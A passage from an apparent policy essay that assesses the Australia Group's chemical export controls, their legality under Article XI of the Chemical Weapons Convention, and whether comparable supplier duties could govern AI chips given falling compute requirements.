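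The best evidence for the controls is Iran's apparent failure to obtain a pesticide plant that the United States suspected could make chemical weapons. Around 1990 the Dutch subsidiary of a British firm planned to build the plant in Iran, but the Dutch government blocked the sale after American lobbying within the Australia Group. Iran then approached Swiss and Italian firms, which withdrew under American pressure, and European diplomats believed that construction had stopped. The no-undercut policy later called for this kind of successive refusal by supplier countries. Zanders, who takes the account from a newspaper report, considers such quiet diplomacy far more effective than prosecution.

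The evidence from Rabta is weaker. West German intelligence reported that Libya had made its mustard gas by makeshift methods that badly corroded the unsuitable equipment. It also rejected American claims that the plant could make nerve agents. The controls and the publicity of 1989 may have kept Libya from buying proper equipment, but Libya may also have chosen badly or hurried. The intelligence service had also already been wrong about one Libyan plant.

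The Australia Group considers itself a success, and its chair wrote in the foreword to the Romania National Agency for Export Controls booklet that the common lists had "significantly restricted opportunities" for weapons programmes to find materials. The chair gave no count of blocked sales or delayed programmes, and instead cited the group's growing membership. That growth shows that governments find the controls useful, but it doesn't show whether weapons programmes have trouble evading them.

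The case against the controls is that each of these governments found another way to buy. Iraq used a middleman, Libya used a false destination and later an Indian supplier, and Syria bought fans that were on no control list. On this view, controls mainly stop honest firms from selling by mistake. That would still be useful, because honest firms are often larger and more capable, and a programme that has lost them may depend on a single trader who could be arrested, though in Iraq's case nobody did so in time. The evidence that controls delayed these programmes and narrowed their choice of suppliers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevented them, and it suggests a delay of about a year for Iraq.

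### What would settle the question?

Published cases tend to make supplier controls look less effective than they are. The United States kept the Dutch government's role in the Iranian case confidential as a condition of Dutch cooperation, and other successful refusals probably stay secret for the same reason. Failures are more likely to become public eventually, through a court case, a journalist or a fallen government's files. The low number of licence refusals doesn't correct for this bias, because buyers who expect a refusal may never apply.

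Comparing the number of countries with chemical weapons in 1985 and today can't isolate the effect of export controls, because other causes changed over the same decades. The Convention and the taboo against chemical weapons gave governments reasons not to want them, which could make the controls look more effective than they were. The chemical industry also spread to more countries, as Brockmann notes, which gave buyers more possible suppliers and could hide a real effect of the controls.

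Purchasing records from the weapons programmes would be much better evidence. If Syria's files gave the price and delivery time of every order in the 1980s, a researcher could compare two chemicals that Britain controlled eleven months apart, dimethyl phosphite first and then trimethyl phosphite. If British supplies of dimethyl phosphite became slower and more expensive during those months while supplies of trimethyl phosphite did not, the control would be the likely cause, because a stronger taboo or a change in Syria's plans should have affected both. The researcher would also have to check whether Syria bought more of the uncontrolled chemical instead, or bought the controlled one in another country. In either case, the control would have changed what Syria bought or where it bought it without slowing the programme.

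Researchers could use governments' denial records to study how much refusals hinder buyers. For each refusal, they would need to know whether the buyer later got the same goods or a substitute, from whom, and how many months it took. Approved exports need checking as well, since Britain does not try to track every shipment it licenses. Inspecting a random sample of approved sales at the buyer's premises would give an estimate of how often licensed goods are diverted.

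Much of this information already exists. Australia Group members have records of the exports they denied, and the OPCW has Syria's declaration of its suppliers, which is classified under the Convention. Governments could let researchers match the two for sales from the 1980s and 1990s. Many of the companies involved have since closed, and the commercial secrets are worth little.

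## Does the Convention permit a suppliers' group to restrict trade among its parties?

The Convention lets its parties license chemical exports to one another and doesn't stop them from coordinating their licensing. But they can't refuse sales for any reason they like, because Article XI commits them not to restrict peaceful trade in ways incompatible with the treaty. Critics of the Australia Group have argued since the negotiations that its controls break this commitment, and no court has ruled on the dispute. The treaty's wording supports the group's right to require licences much more than it supports some of the group's arguments for them.

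### What the parties promise in Article XI

The first paragraph of the article, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI* reproduces it, tells parties to implement the Convention in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development. The second contains five more specific provisions, all of them "subject to the provisions of this Convention":

- (a) Parties have the right to research, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals.
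- (b) They undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for permitted purposes.
- (c) They may not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the Convention and would impede peaceful trade in chemistry.
- (d) They may not use the Convention as grounds for measures it neither provides for nor permits, or use another international agreement for an aim inconsistent with it.
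- (e) They undertake to review their existing rules on chemical trade and make them consistent with the Convention's object and purpose.

The Australia Group's Guidelines present its controls as consistent with Article I. The 2005 version, in the Romania National Agency for Export Controls booklet, adds that the controls, in accordance with Article XI, are not intended to impede trade "that could not contribute to" chemical or biological weapons activities or terrorism.

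That assurance is narrower than the treaty's promise. Article XI protects trade for peaceful purposes, which includes an ink maker's order of thiodiglycol. But thiodiglycol *could* contribute to a weapon, whoever buys it, and so could nearly everything else on the group's lists, so the assurance covers almost none of the trade that the group controls.

### The argument against the group

According to Brockmann, non-aligned states, mostly developing countries that belonged to neither Cold War bloc, argued that Article XI would rule out barriers to trade in chemicals. Their argument treats the Convention as a bargain in which a state gives up chemical weapons and opens its industry to inspectors, and in return may buy and sell chemicals for peaceful use. Under this bargain, if exporters add their own barriers, the state has met its obligations without getting the trade it was due.

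The treaty's trade rules support this view. The negotiators restricted Schedule 2 and 3 sales to non-parties but required no licence for the same sales between parties, a difference that can reasonably be seen as deliberate.

The critics also object to who makes the decision. OPCW inspectors can establish the facts when one party to the Convention suspects another, but the Guidelines leave a single exporting government to judge the buyer and the buyer's country, sometimes on secret intelligence. The buyer cannot appeal that judgment to the OPCW. Forty-two of the Convention's 193 parties wrote the Guidelines, and those governments chose one another as members.

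There are real cases behind the complaint, including India's. GAO found that from 1996 onward the United States refused exports of listed items to several countries, including India and China, which were both original parties to the Convention. India later satisfied every member of the Australia Group and joined in 2018. The earlier refusals to India may still have been justified, since it declared a chemical weapons stockpile after the Convention entered into force.

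A country's good standing is poor evidence about a particular buyer there, especially a trading company that the OPCW doesn't inspect. This weakens the bargain argument, because a country's acceptance of inspections cannot replace an exporter's own check on the buyer.

### The group's reply

The group's first answer is that its members are carrying out the treaty. A government that has promised never to assist a weapons programme needs a way to find out what its firms are selling and to whom.

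This is sensible policy, but the never-assist clause doesn't strictly require it. If assistance requires knowledge, a government that doesn't license exports will often lack that knowledge and so not breach the clause. The Article VI duty to take the necessary measures against misuse of toxic chemicals and precursors is a better legal basis.

The group also argues, in the 2005 booklet, that members refuse exports only over well-founded concerns and that the effect on total trade is minimal. But the critics object to how the burden is distributed, and a small effect on world trade can be a large one for a few importers. Some of those importers are parties to the Convention. The Australia Group's June 2026 statement names Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries whose proliferation activities concern it, and Russia and Iran are parties.

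The low number of refusals is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it leaves out sales that governments discouraged before anyone applied for a licence.

In its 40th-anniversary statement, the Australia Group (2025) went further and said its work provides the "confidence, trust and assurance" that legitimate trade needs. A company that fears prosecution may well be more willing to sell a sensitive chemical once its government has approved the buyer. But the statement gives no example, and the benefit would be hard to measure.

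Finally, the group points out that each government makes its own licensing decisions.

### How both arguments fare under Article XI(2)

The last of these replies is weak because subparagraph (c) covers "any restrictions" that parties maintain among themselves. A national licensing rule is a restriction whether or not a treaty requires it, so each government has to justify its own rules.

The wording of (c) is also a problem for the critics, because it prohibits only restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Reading it as a ban on all barriers to peaceful trade ignores that qualifier. But if (c) prohibited only what other articles already forbid, the negotiators would have had little reason to include it.

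A reading between these extremes fits the text better. The Convention requires parties both to keep chemicals out of weapons and to facilitate peaceful exchange as fully as possible. A restriction is compatible with both duties if it addresses a real risk of diversion and doesn't hinder peaceful trade more than that risk warrants.

Suppose Germany receives an application to export 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a trading company in Jordan. If Germany refused because the company wouldn't name its customer, Jordan would have little to complain about, since a Jordanian ink maker could still get a licence. If Germany turned down every Jordanian buyer because it distrusted the region, Jordan would have a good case. If Germany refused in order to protect a German ink maker from a Jordanian competitor, that would clearly be a breach, but Jordan would struggle to prove the motive.

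Subparagraph (d) is harder for the group to answer because it justifies its controls by citing the Convention. Critics can argue that the Verification Annex sets out the trade measures the parties agreed on, and that a licence requirement for thiodiglycol exports to another party isn't one of them. For chemicals, Article VI's duty to take necessary measures is a good answer to that argument.

That duty doesn't justify controls on reactors and heat exchangers, because it covers only toxic chemicals and their precursors, while the promise of the fullest possible exchange in (b) expressly includes equipment. The group has to base its equipment controls on the never-assist clause, which covers equipment but doesn't mention licensing. A government could instead defend these controls as ordinary security policy, like the controls of 1984, since (d) limits only measures that states justify by citing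 the Convention. But the Guidelines cite the Convention, so members cannot easily rely on that defence.

The wording permits licensing and refusals based on evidence about a particular buyer, but not a general policy of withholding peaceful goods from a party that members distrust, at least without evidence that such a broad refusal is necessary. The International Court of Justice could settle the matter through an advisory opinion. The OPCW may request one if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but never has.

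### From the 1992 promise to Resolution 1540

Australia was on both sides of this dispute in 1992, chairing the suppliers' group while trying to rescue the treaty. Timothy McCormack writes that the negotiations had stagnated so badly that many people expected them to fail, and that several speakers at the 1993 signing ceremony praised Australia for a major initiative early in 1992.

In August 1992 Australia promised the Conference on Disarmament, on behalf of the Australia Group, that members would review their export controls in light of the Convention's implementation, aiming to remove them for parties in full compliance.

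The members have kept the controls and added many more precursors to their list. The group can say that Australia promised a review and stated an aim but set no deadline, and that some parties, such as Syria, did not comply. But members also require licences for exports to parties that nobody accuses of a violation, which is hard to reconcile with Australia's aim.

Many developing countries came to see the group's activities as incompatible with the aims of disarmament during the 1990s and 2000s, according to The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, the introduction to a 2024 collection edited by Zanders. The group also extended its controls to biological weapons in the early 1990s, and Brockmann writes that it became a major point of contention in the negotiations on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

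The attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments more worried about terrorists and more willing to accept export controls. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, a binding resolution that requires all states to maintain "appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls" over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Since then it has been hard to argue that licensing chemical exports is unlawful in itself.

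The resolution doesn't mention the Australia Group and is mainly concerned with keeping weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. The Council also specified that none of the resolution's obligations should be interpreted as altering the rights of parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a party that relied on Article XI before 2004 can still rely on it.

In practice, Resolution 1540 greatly extended the group's influence. Many states that had no part in writing the group's control lists introduced export controls after the resolution. Brockmann reports that most of them use some version of those lists, often by adopting the EU's list, which incorporates them.

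### China's "peaceful uses" resolutions

China took the dispute to the UN General Assembly in 2021 with a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2021) passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 27 sponsors, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Syria. The Assembly adopted a second resolution under the same title in December 2022 and a third in December 2024, which passed by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions.

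Support grew by 27 votes in three years, while the number of votes against stayed the same. Most of the growth probably came from states that had previously abstained or not voted. According to Brockmann, every member of the Australia Group voted against the resolutions or abstained. Argentina moved from abstention to opposition in 2024, and India abstained all three times. So at least 12 of the 53 votes against the 2024 resolution came from outside the group.

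The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who said it had again passed with a high vote and called for the removal of undue restrictions. The spokesman also condemned the abuse of export controls and listed AI among the technologies where the gap between rich and poor countries is widening.

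General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. Judging by the Chinese summary in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), this one also leaves the legal question open, since it urges states to avoid restrictive measures inconsistent with their international obligations. An Australia Group member could accept that wording without changing any licensing decisions, because it already believes its controls are consistent with the Convention.

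The votes show that many governments want a say in export-control rules, but they were not a judgment on the Australia Group in particular. Brockmann finds that the resolutions appealed to many grievances, including unilateral sanctions and individual licensing decisions, and states can vote for them while running strict controls at home. Kazakhstan sponsored the 2021 resolution and voted for the next two, although it had declared in 2015 that it would follow the group's Guidelines. Kiribati, another sponsor, makes it a crime to export a scheduled chemical without official consent.

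### Who can join the group

A state that wants such a say in the Australia Group has to persuade every existing member. It must be a party in good standing to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, and it must make, export or tranship items on the group's lists. It also needs effective export controls and penalties it is willing to enforce. Finally, it must participate in a way that strengthens the group's effectiveness, a criterion vague enough to justify rejecting almost any applicant.

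A country that wants to join first expresses interest. Members decide by a silence procedure whether to consider its application, then examine it and decide by consensus whether to admit the country. Since Croatia joined in 2007, they have admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018. Of the 42 member countries, 33 are European, counting Cyprus and Türkiye, and none is African.

The consensus rule has a practical justification. Members share intelligence and confidential information about refused sales, and they would share less with a government they didn't trust. A new member can also block changes to the control lists. Admitting China would bring a major supplier under the no-undercut policy, but it would also give China a veto.

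Exclusion from the Australia Group disadvantages a buyer less than critics sometimes suggest. Members also license exports to one another, so joining doesn't generally exempt a country's importers from the controls. Members may use faster procedures for destinations they trust, but the Guidelines don't reserve these for other members. Outsiders mainly lack influence over what goes on the lists and how governments apply them.

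Since 2014 a state has also been able to become an adherent, without anyone's approval, by declaring that it will follow the Guidelines and the control lists. Kazakhstan was the only adherent for a decade, until Albania and Montenegro became adherents in 2025. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere, but had not formally done so by June 2025.

Brockmann suggests that some governments regard adherence as second-class membership, and that description seems fair. An adherent takes on the group's export rules and receives briefings and more information, but it has no vote, and the group has ruled out an automatic route to full membership.

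Brockmann recommends that the group seek better regional representation, "at least among its adherents", and publish more guidance for everyone. More adherents would extend the controls to more exporters, but the complaint that a self-selected group writes the rules would still apply. The group could respond to that complaint more directly by publishing how many exports to Convention parties its members refuse each year, and on what general grounds. Importing countries could then judge whether the refusals are as rare and well founded as the group maintains, and members would not have to name any buyers.

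## How do dual-use chemicals and AI chips compare as objects of supplier duties?

Chip suppliers are in some ways easier to hold accountable than chemical firms, because very few companies make AI chips and those companies could keep some control over the chips after selling them. Other differences between chips and chemicals weaken the case for supplier duties. The most serious is that the same chips can do more each year, as developers find ways to train models with less computation.

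### The case for the analogy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced chips as they treat the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. States have long restricted fissile material for nuclear weapons, precursors for chemical weapons and pathogens for biological weapons. The paper regards compute as the corresponding critical input for AI and cites the Australia Group as an example of how exporters coordinate.

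They choose compute because it largely determines what a model can do. They report a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's compute and its performance on standard tests, and say the relationship has held as compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. Since officials can also count and withhold chips, the authors want sellers of high-end chips to apply for licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Enforcement officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to scrap obsolete chips under supervision.

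The proposal is narrower than the comparison with weapons materials suggests. It targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and the authors doubt that AI companies could protect their models from a superpower's spies. They also credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from such weapons rare, but give no example. The chemical cases support a weaker claim, since controls narrowed Iraq's choice of suppliers and perhaps delayed it by a year. More compute correlates with more capability, but a fixed amount of compute need not always produce the same capability.

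In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) study five institutional arrangements, including the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention, and conclude that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a Soviet programme that employed more than 50,000 people went undetected under it. They also note that the OPCW reserves some seats on its Executive Council for the states in each region with the most advanced chemical industries. An AI agency could similarly give extra weight to the leading AI states. They also conclude that an agreement should offer its members benefits, as the OPCW does by supporting peaceful chemistry, and must keep up with technical change.

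The contrast between the two conventions is a good argument for inspections. Wasil and colleagues attribute some of the OPCW's success to its power to make challenge inspections, but no party has ever requested one, so its routine visits to declared plants are a better precedent. Wasil and colleagues' lesson about technical change may be the hardest to follow. Novichok agents came under the Convention's reporting and transfer rules about 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, it falls to about a twelfth in that time.

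Most of these lessons about how to run an agreement would apply to any dangerous technology. But whether a chip supplier can carry the same duties as a chemical supplier depends on the goods.

### Eight properties compared

| Property | Dual-use chemicals | AI chips | Effect on a supplier duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Many firms in dozens of countries | One to three firms at many steps | Strengthens it |
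| Ease of tracking | Hard once the buyer mixes or repacks them | Easy in large data centres, hard in small groups | Strengthens it at large scale |
| Durability | Production uses them up | Chips work for years | Makes it last longer |
| Access | The user needs the goods | The user can rent them from another country | Strengthens it if the cloud company bears it |
| Quantity and harm | Chemistry fixes the maximum yield | The same chips achieve more each year | Weakens it |
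| Substitutes | Other precursors and sellers | Older or scattered chips, better algorithms, released models | Weakens it |
| Legitimate use | Most of the trade | Nearly all of the trade, with no clear line around misuse | Weakens it |
| Built-in controls | None in the product | Location reports and remote locks are possible | Could strengthen it |

**Number of suppliers.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. It also reports that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of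 the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. These figures are from 2020 to 2023, and the exact shares may have changed.

Belfield compares AI chips with nuclear goods, but the contrast between chips and chemicals is probably just as sharp. In 2026, 37 parties to the Convention expected activity at plants that handle Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals. A duty on chip suppliers would need the agreement of far fewer governments, and a seller not bound by it would find it much harder to fill an order that bound suppliers had refused.

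However, this concentration is only at the top of the supply chain. Chips pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies before they reach a user, and any of these can divert them. Iraq's thiodiglycol came from manufacturers in two Australia Group countries, but it reached Iraq through van Anraat's companies.

Commentators also disagree about how long the concentration will last. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls it temporary because Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett wants governments to preserve the concentration by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have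 drafted a treaty to restrain AI development. Copying an existing process should take less time than inventing one, so a supplier duty should not rely on today's concentration lasting for decades.

**Tracking.** Chips come in countable units with published specifications. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, then checking the chain of custody with random audits. Thiodiglycol can't be tracked this way because a buyer can repack it or mix it into something else. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which also makes inspection easier.

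Small groups of chips are harder to detect than large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily, which is plausible for a site with tens of thousands of chips. But 760 H100s, at up to 700 watts each, draw about half a megawatt before cooling, and a building with that demand would not stand out in an industrial district. Barnett warns that even if most chips stay easy to find, the untracked remainder could become large enough for a dangerous training run.

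A chemical exporter's check mostly has to be right once, because the factory uses up what it bought. A chip can be used for one job after another for years, and in that time even an honest buyer may change its plans, sell the chips or go bankrupt. A supplier's duty that ended at delivery would not cover these changes. But because chips last, an inspector can also return the next year and count them, whereas nobody can recover a precursor that has already become mustard agent.

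A developer can train an AI model on chips it only accesses remotely, whereas a maker of mustard agent has to physically obtain the precursor. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) justified its new rule on remote access on the grounds that buyers could otherwise get round the restrictions on shipments by using data centres in third countries.

Renting out chips is mostly an advantage for the supplier. A chemical firm would have similar control if it kept the thiodiglycol in its own tanks and let customers run their reactions there. It would know how much each customer used and could stop a reaction halfway. Barnett therefore advises governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead. A customer could still divide a training run among several cloud companies, none of which would see anything unusual. A company could watch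 its customers more closely, but they would have less privacy. Cutting a customer off is also most useful before the run ends, because afterwards the customer can take the model elsewhere.

**Substitutes.** A weapons programme that cannot get one precursor can try another, which helps to explain why the Australia Group's list has grown from 5 chemicals to 91. An AI developer has more substitutes. It can use more chips of an older type, or spread a training run over many small sites. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, using the computers of participants who did not have to trust one another. A developer can also skip most of the training by downloading a released model. AI Frontiers argues that if such models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile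 controlled chips. Several of these substitutes involve no new sale of chips, so a duty on chip suppliers cannot cover them.

**Built-in controls.** Engineers can design a chip so that its rough location can be checked remotely. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that several such measurements could place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip could also need regular cryptographic permission to keep working, or be blocked from connecting to chips not on an approved list. The closest chemical equivalent they mention is a plant that injects a neutraliser when it detects unauthorised extraction of a hazardous chemical, but this doesn't protect chemicals that have already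 left the plant.

Hendrycks and colleagues think firmware updates, which change the software closest to the hardware, could add these functions to existing chips. They expect this to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, not to provide perfect security. Barnett sets a higher standard because an agreement between rival states needs mechanisms that can withstand attack by a government. Barnett finds that the technology must advance beyond prototypes to meet that standard. Both views can be right, since a mechanism that stops most smugglers may still fail against an intelligence agency.

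Such features would also make it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance. A chemical firm can often say it didn't know where its product went, but a chip company can't say that after receiving a location report from a country where the chip shouldn't be. If the never-assist clause requires knowledge, a similar clause for AI would bind the company's government more tightly once that government received the report. But foreign customers may not want chips that someone else can switch off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists decoupling, in which buyers turn to other suppliers, among the risks of controlling compute.

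### What a fixed quantity can do

Each molecule of thiodiglycol can become at most one molecule of mustard agent. Twenty tonnes can therefore yield at most about 26 tonnes of agent, and no future discovery will raise that limit. A threshold in tonnes corresponds to the same maximum amount of agent today as it did when the Convention's negotiators agreed on it.

Compute has no such constant, as a worked example shows. With the 16-bit numbers that developers have commonly used for training, an H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Suppose that a developer gets 40 per cent of the 16-bit speed in practice. Sixteen H100s then perform

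16 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At that rate they need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty uses both 16 H100s and 10^24 FLOP as thresholds.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new US rule that applies when a data centre provides companies from China and certain other countries with more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it 15,832 TPP, so the US threshold equals about 760 H100s. That many H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

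Today, 16 chips look harmless by this measure because few developers would wait five years for one training run. But if the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 3.7 × 10^22. The same 16 chips could do that in 68 days, without any further sale to their owner.

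### How fast is the requirement falling?

Threefold a year is towards the low end of recent estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three figures that work out to roughly three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

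Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the central estimate at sixfold. They combined results from 38 tests into one capability score, *C*, and modelled it as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave them an average *k* of 0.168, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training method. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The weak point is *k*. Depending on which family they used, the answer ranged from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

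MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two months. It tracks the model that has reached each level with the least compute so far.

The results depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In the table below, the second column shows how long 16 H100s would need, after three years of progress, to reach a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The other columns show how long it would be before 16 or 760 H100s could match Grok 4's training run (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) with a year of training.

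| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | 16 chips, after three years | Wait until 16 chips match Grok 4's run | Wait until 760 chips match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 228 days | 11 years | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 68 days | 7 years | 4 years |
| 6-fold | 8 days | 4 years | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 12 minutes | 2 years | 1 year |

Twelve minutes is hard to believe, which suggests that a sixtyfold rate could not continue for three years. Small groups of chips may also benefit less than the other rows imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older network design with the transformer, and they rebalanced model size against the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this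 with a method that halves the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10^25.

If future advances follow that pattern, the owner of 16 chips gains less than the table shows. The threefold row still seems a fair working assumption, because the shrunken run in the example uses over 10^22 FLOP, which is small by current standards but far above the low end of Forethought's illustration. The owner can also save compute by training a model to imitate larger ones, and Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their estimate.

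A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest doing this whenever a model reaches a given level on broad tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They note that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament. That is much faster than amending the Convention's Schedules, but lowering the threshold would not fully solve the problem. To keep pace with a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, a threshold of 760 chips would have to drop to about 28 within three years. Officials would then have to check purchases of three or four ordinary servers, and many of the chips that concerned them would already have been sold without a check.

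### The product can be copied

Iraq needed a steady supply of thiodiglycol to replace the mustard agent used up by every shell it fired, so an exporter who stopped selling could still reduce the amount Iraq had available the next year. An AI developer needs only one successful training run. That run produces a file of weights, which the developer still has if its supply of chips is later cut off.

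Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, and puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold such a model. So the 16 chips that would have needed years to train it can run it as soon as someone provides a copy.

A state can destroy its chemical weapons in front of inspectors, but Barnett doubts that a developer could similarly show that it had deleted a model. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and an insider could have taken one before inspectors arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise regard the public release of weights as irreversible, and propose an international ban on releasing models that match expert virologists.

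Chip suppliers keep some influence after a model leaks. A single copy on 16 chips can serve only so many users or carry out so many tasks at once, and running thousands of copies takes far more hardware. A supplier's refusal to sell therefore still matters for harms that depend on scale, such as a very large fraud operation, but it matters much less when the danger is a single good answer to a question about a pathogen.

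### Is AI too general-purpose for weapons rules?

AI Frontiers argues against using nuclear controls as a model for AI. Nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important strategic use and supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every sector. Governments can withhold plutonium, but they have no comparable control over any input to AI, as the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China shows. A single crude bomb transforms a state's position, while AI gains value gradually as its performance improves. The commentary instead favours building on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

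Much of this counts against the nuclear model but not the chemical one. The Convention and the Australia Group already deal with ingredients of ink, shampoo and toothpaste by examining purposes and individual buyers, and governments approve most applications. The danger from chemical weapons also rises gradually with quantity, which is why the Convention has thresholds in tonnes. Chemicals were smuggled too, and the controls may still have been worthwhile because of the delay they caused. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls cause delay.

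Compute controls can also leave nearly all users alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends exempting small-scale AI compute and all computing unrelated to AI. Belfield expects that rules for the largest training runs would apply to only five to ten companies. Such narrow controls work while dangerous models need enormous training runs, but they become less effective as the compute needed falls.

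Standards for the use of AI are not enough on their own, because they bind only people a regulator can find. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that authorities could not reliably identify every deployment of a model, since each copy needs little compute and thieves can steal the weights. It concludes that governments also need rules for development, which it compares with the Convention's rules on precursors.

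Part of the objection still holds despite these replies. A chemist who makes mustard agent is plainly no longer making ink, and the Convention's purpose test depends on that kind of difference. A developer who trains a capable general model does the same work whether the model later helps a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. The developer may have no harmful purpose and still produce something dangerous. A chip supplier who asks what the chips are for can get a truthful answer, "a general-purpose model", and learn almost nothing about the risk. The supplier would have to ask how capable the model will be and who will be able to use it, and the developer may not know either until training is over.

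### Which differences matter most to a supplier

The differences that favour supplier duties apply mainly to large groups of chips before and during training. At that stage there are few sellers, the data centres are hard to hide, and a cloud company can stop a run it has reason to distrust. In these respects chip suppliers are better placed than the makers of thiodiglycol were, and it is reasonable to expect more of them, including checks that continue after the sale.

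The differences that weaken the case for such duties apply to small groups of chips and to finished models. A supplier cannot be answerable for an algorithm published after it sold the chips, or for a copied file. The boundary of misuse is vague at every scale, and a written definition could make it clearer but would not address falling compute requirements.

A supplier duty can therefore at most delay a buyer. At a threefold yearly fall, a buyer limited to 760 H100s would need almost four years to match Grok 4's training run, and at a sixfold fall about two. Either delay would be longer than the one chemical controls seem to have caused Iraq. But the estimate assumes that the buyer trains its own model. If someone leaks or releases the weights of a comparable model, the buyer can use them immediately.

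## What could a never-assist clause for AI forbid?

A never-assist clause needs a clear definition of the acts that parties may not assist. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I lists what parties may not do with chemical weapons, and Article II defines those weapons. No treaty yet prohibits states from building or using a defined class of AI system. If negotiators copied "assist, encourage or induce" into an AI treaty, the clause would forbid nothing until the negotiators also agreed on which acts to prohibit.

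### What the existing clause already covers

Providing AI or computing power is already unlawful in some cases, because the Convention forbids helping a chemical weapons programme "in any way", even if no goods cross a border. A government would break this rule if it let a foreign army use its supercomputer, knowing that the army would design a nerve agent on it. It would also break the rule if it knowingly gave the army a model that plans the synthesis of toxic chemicals.

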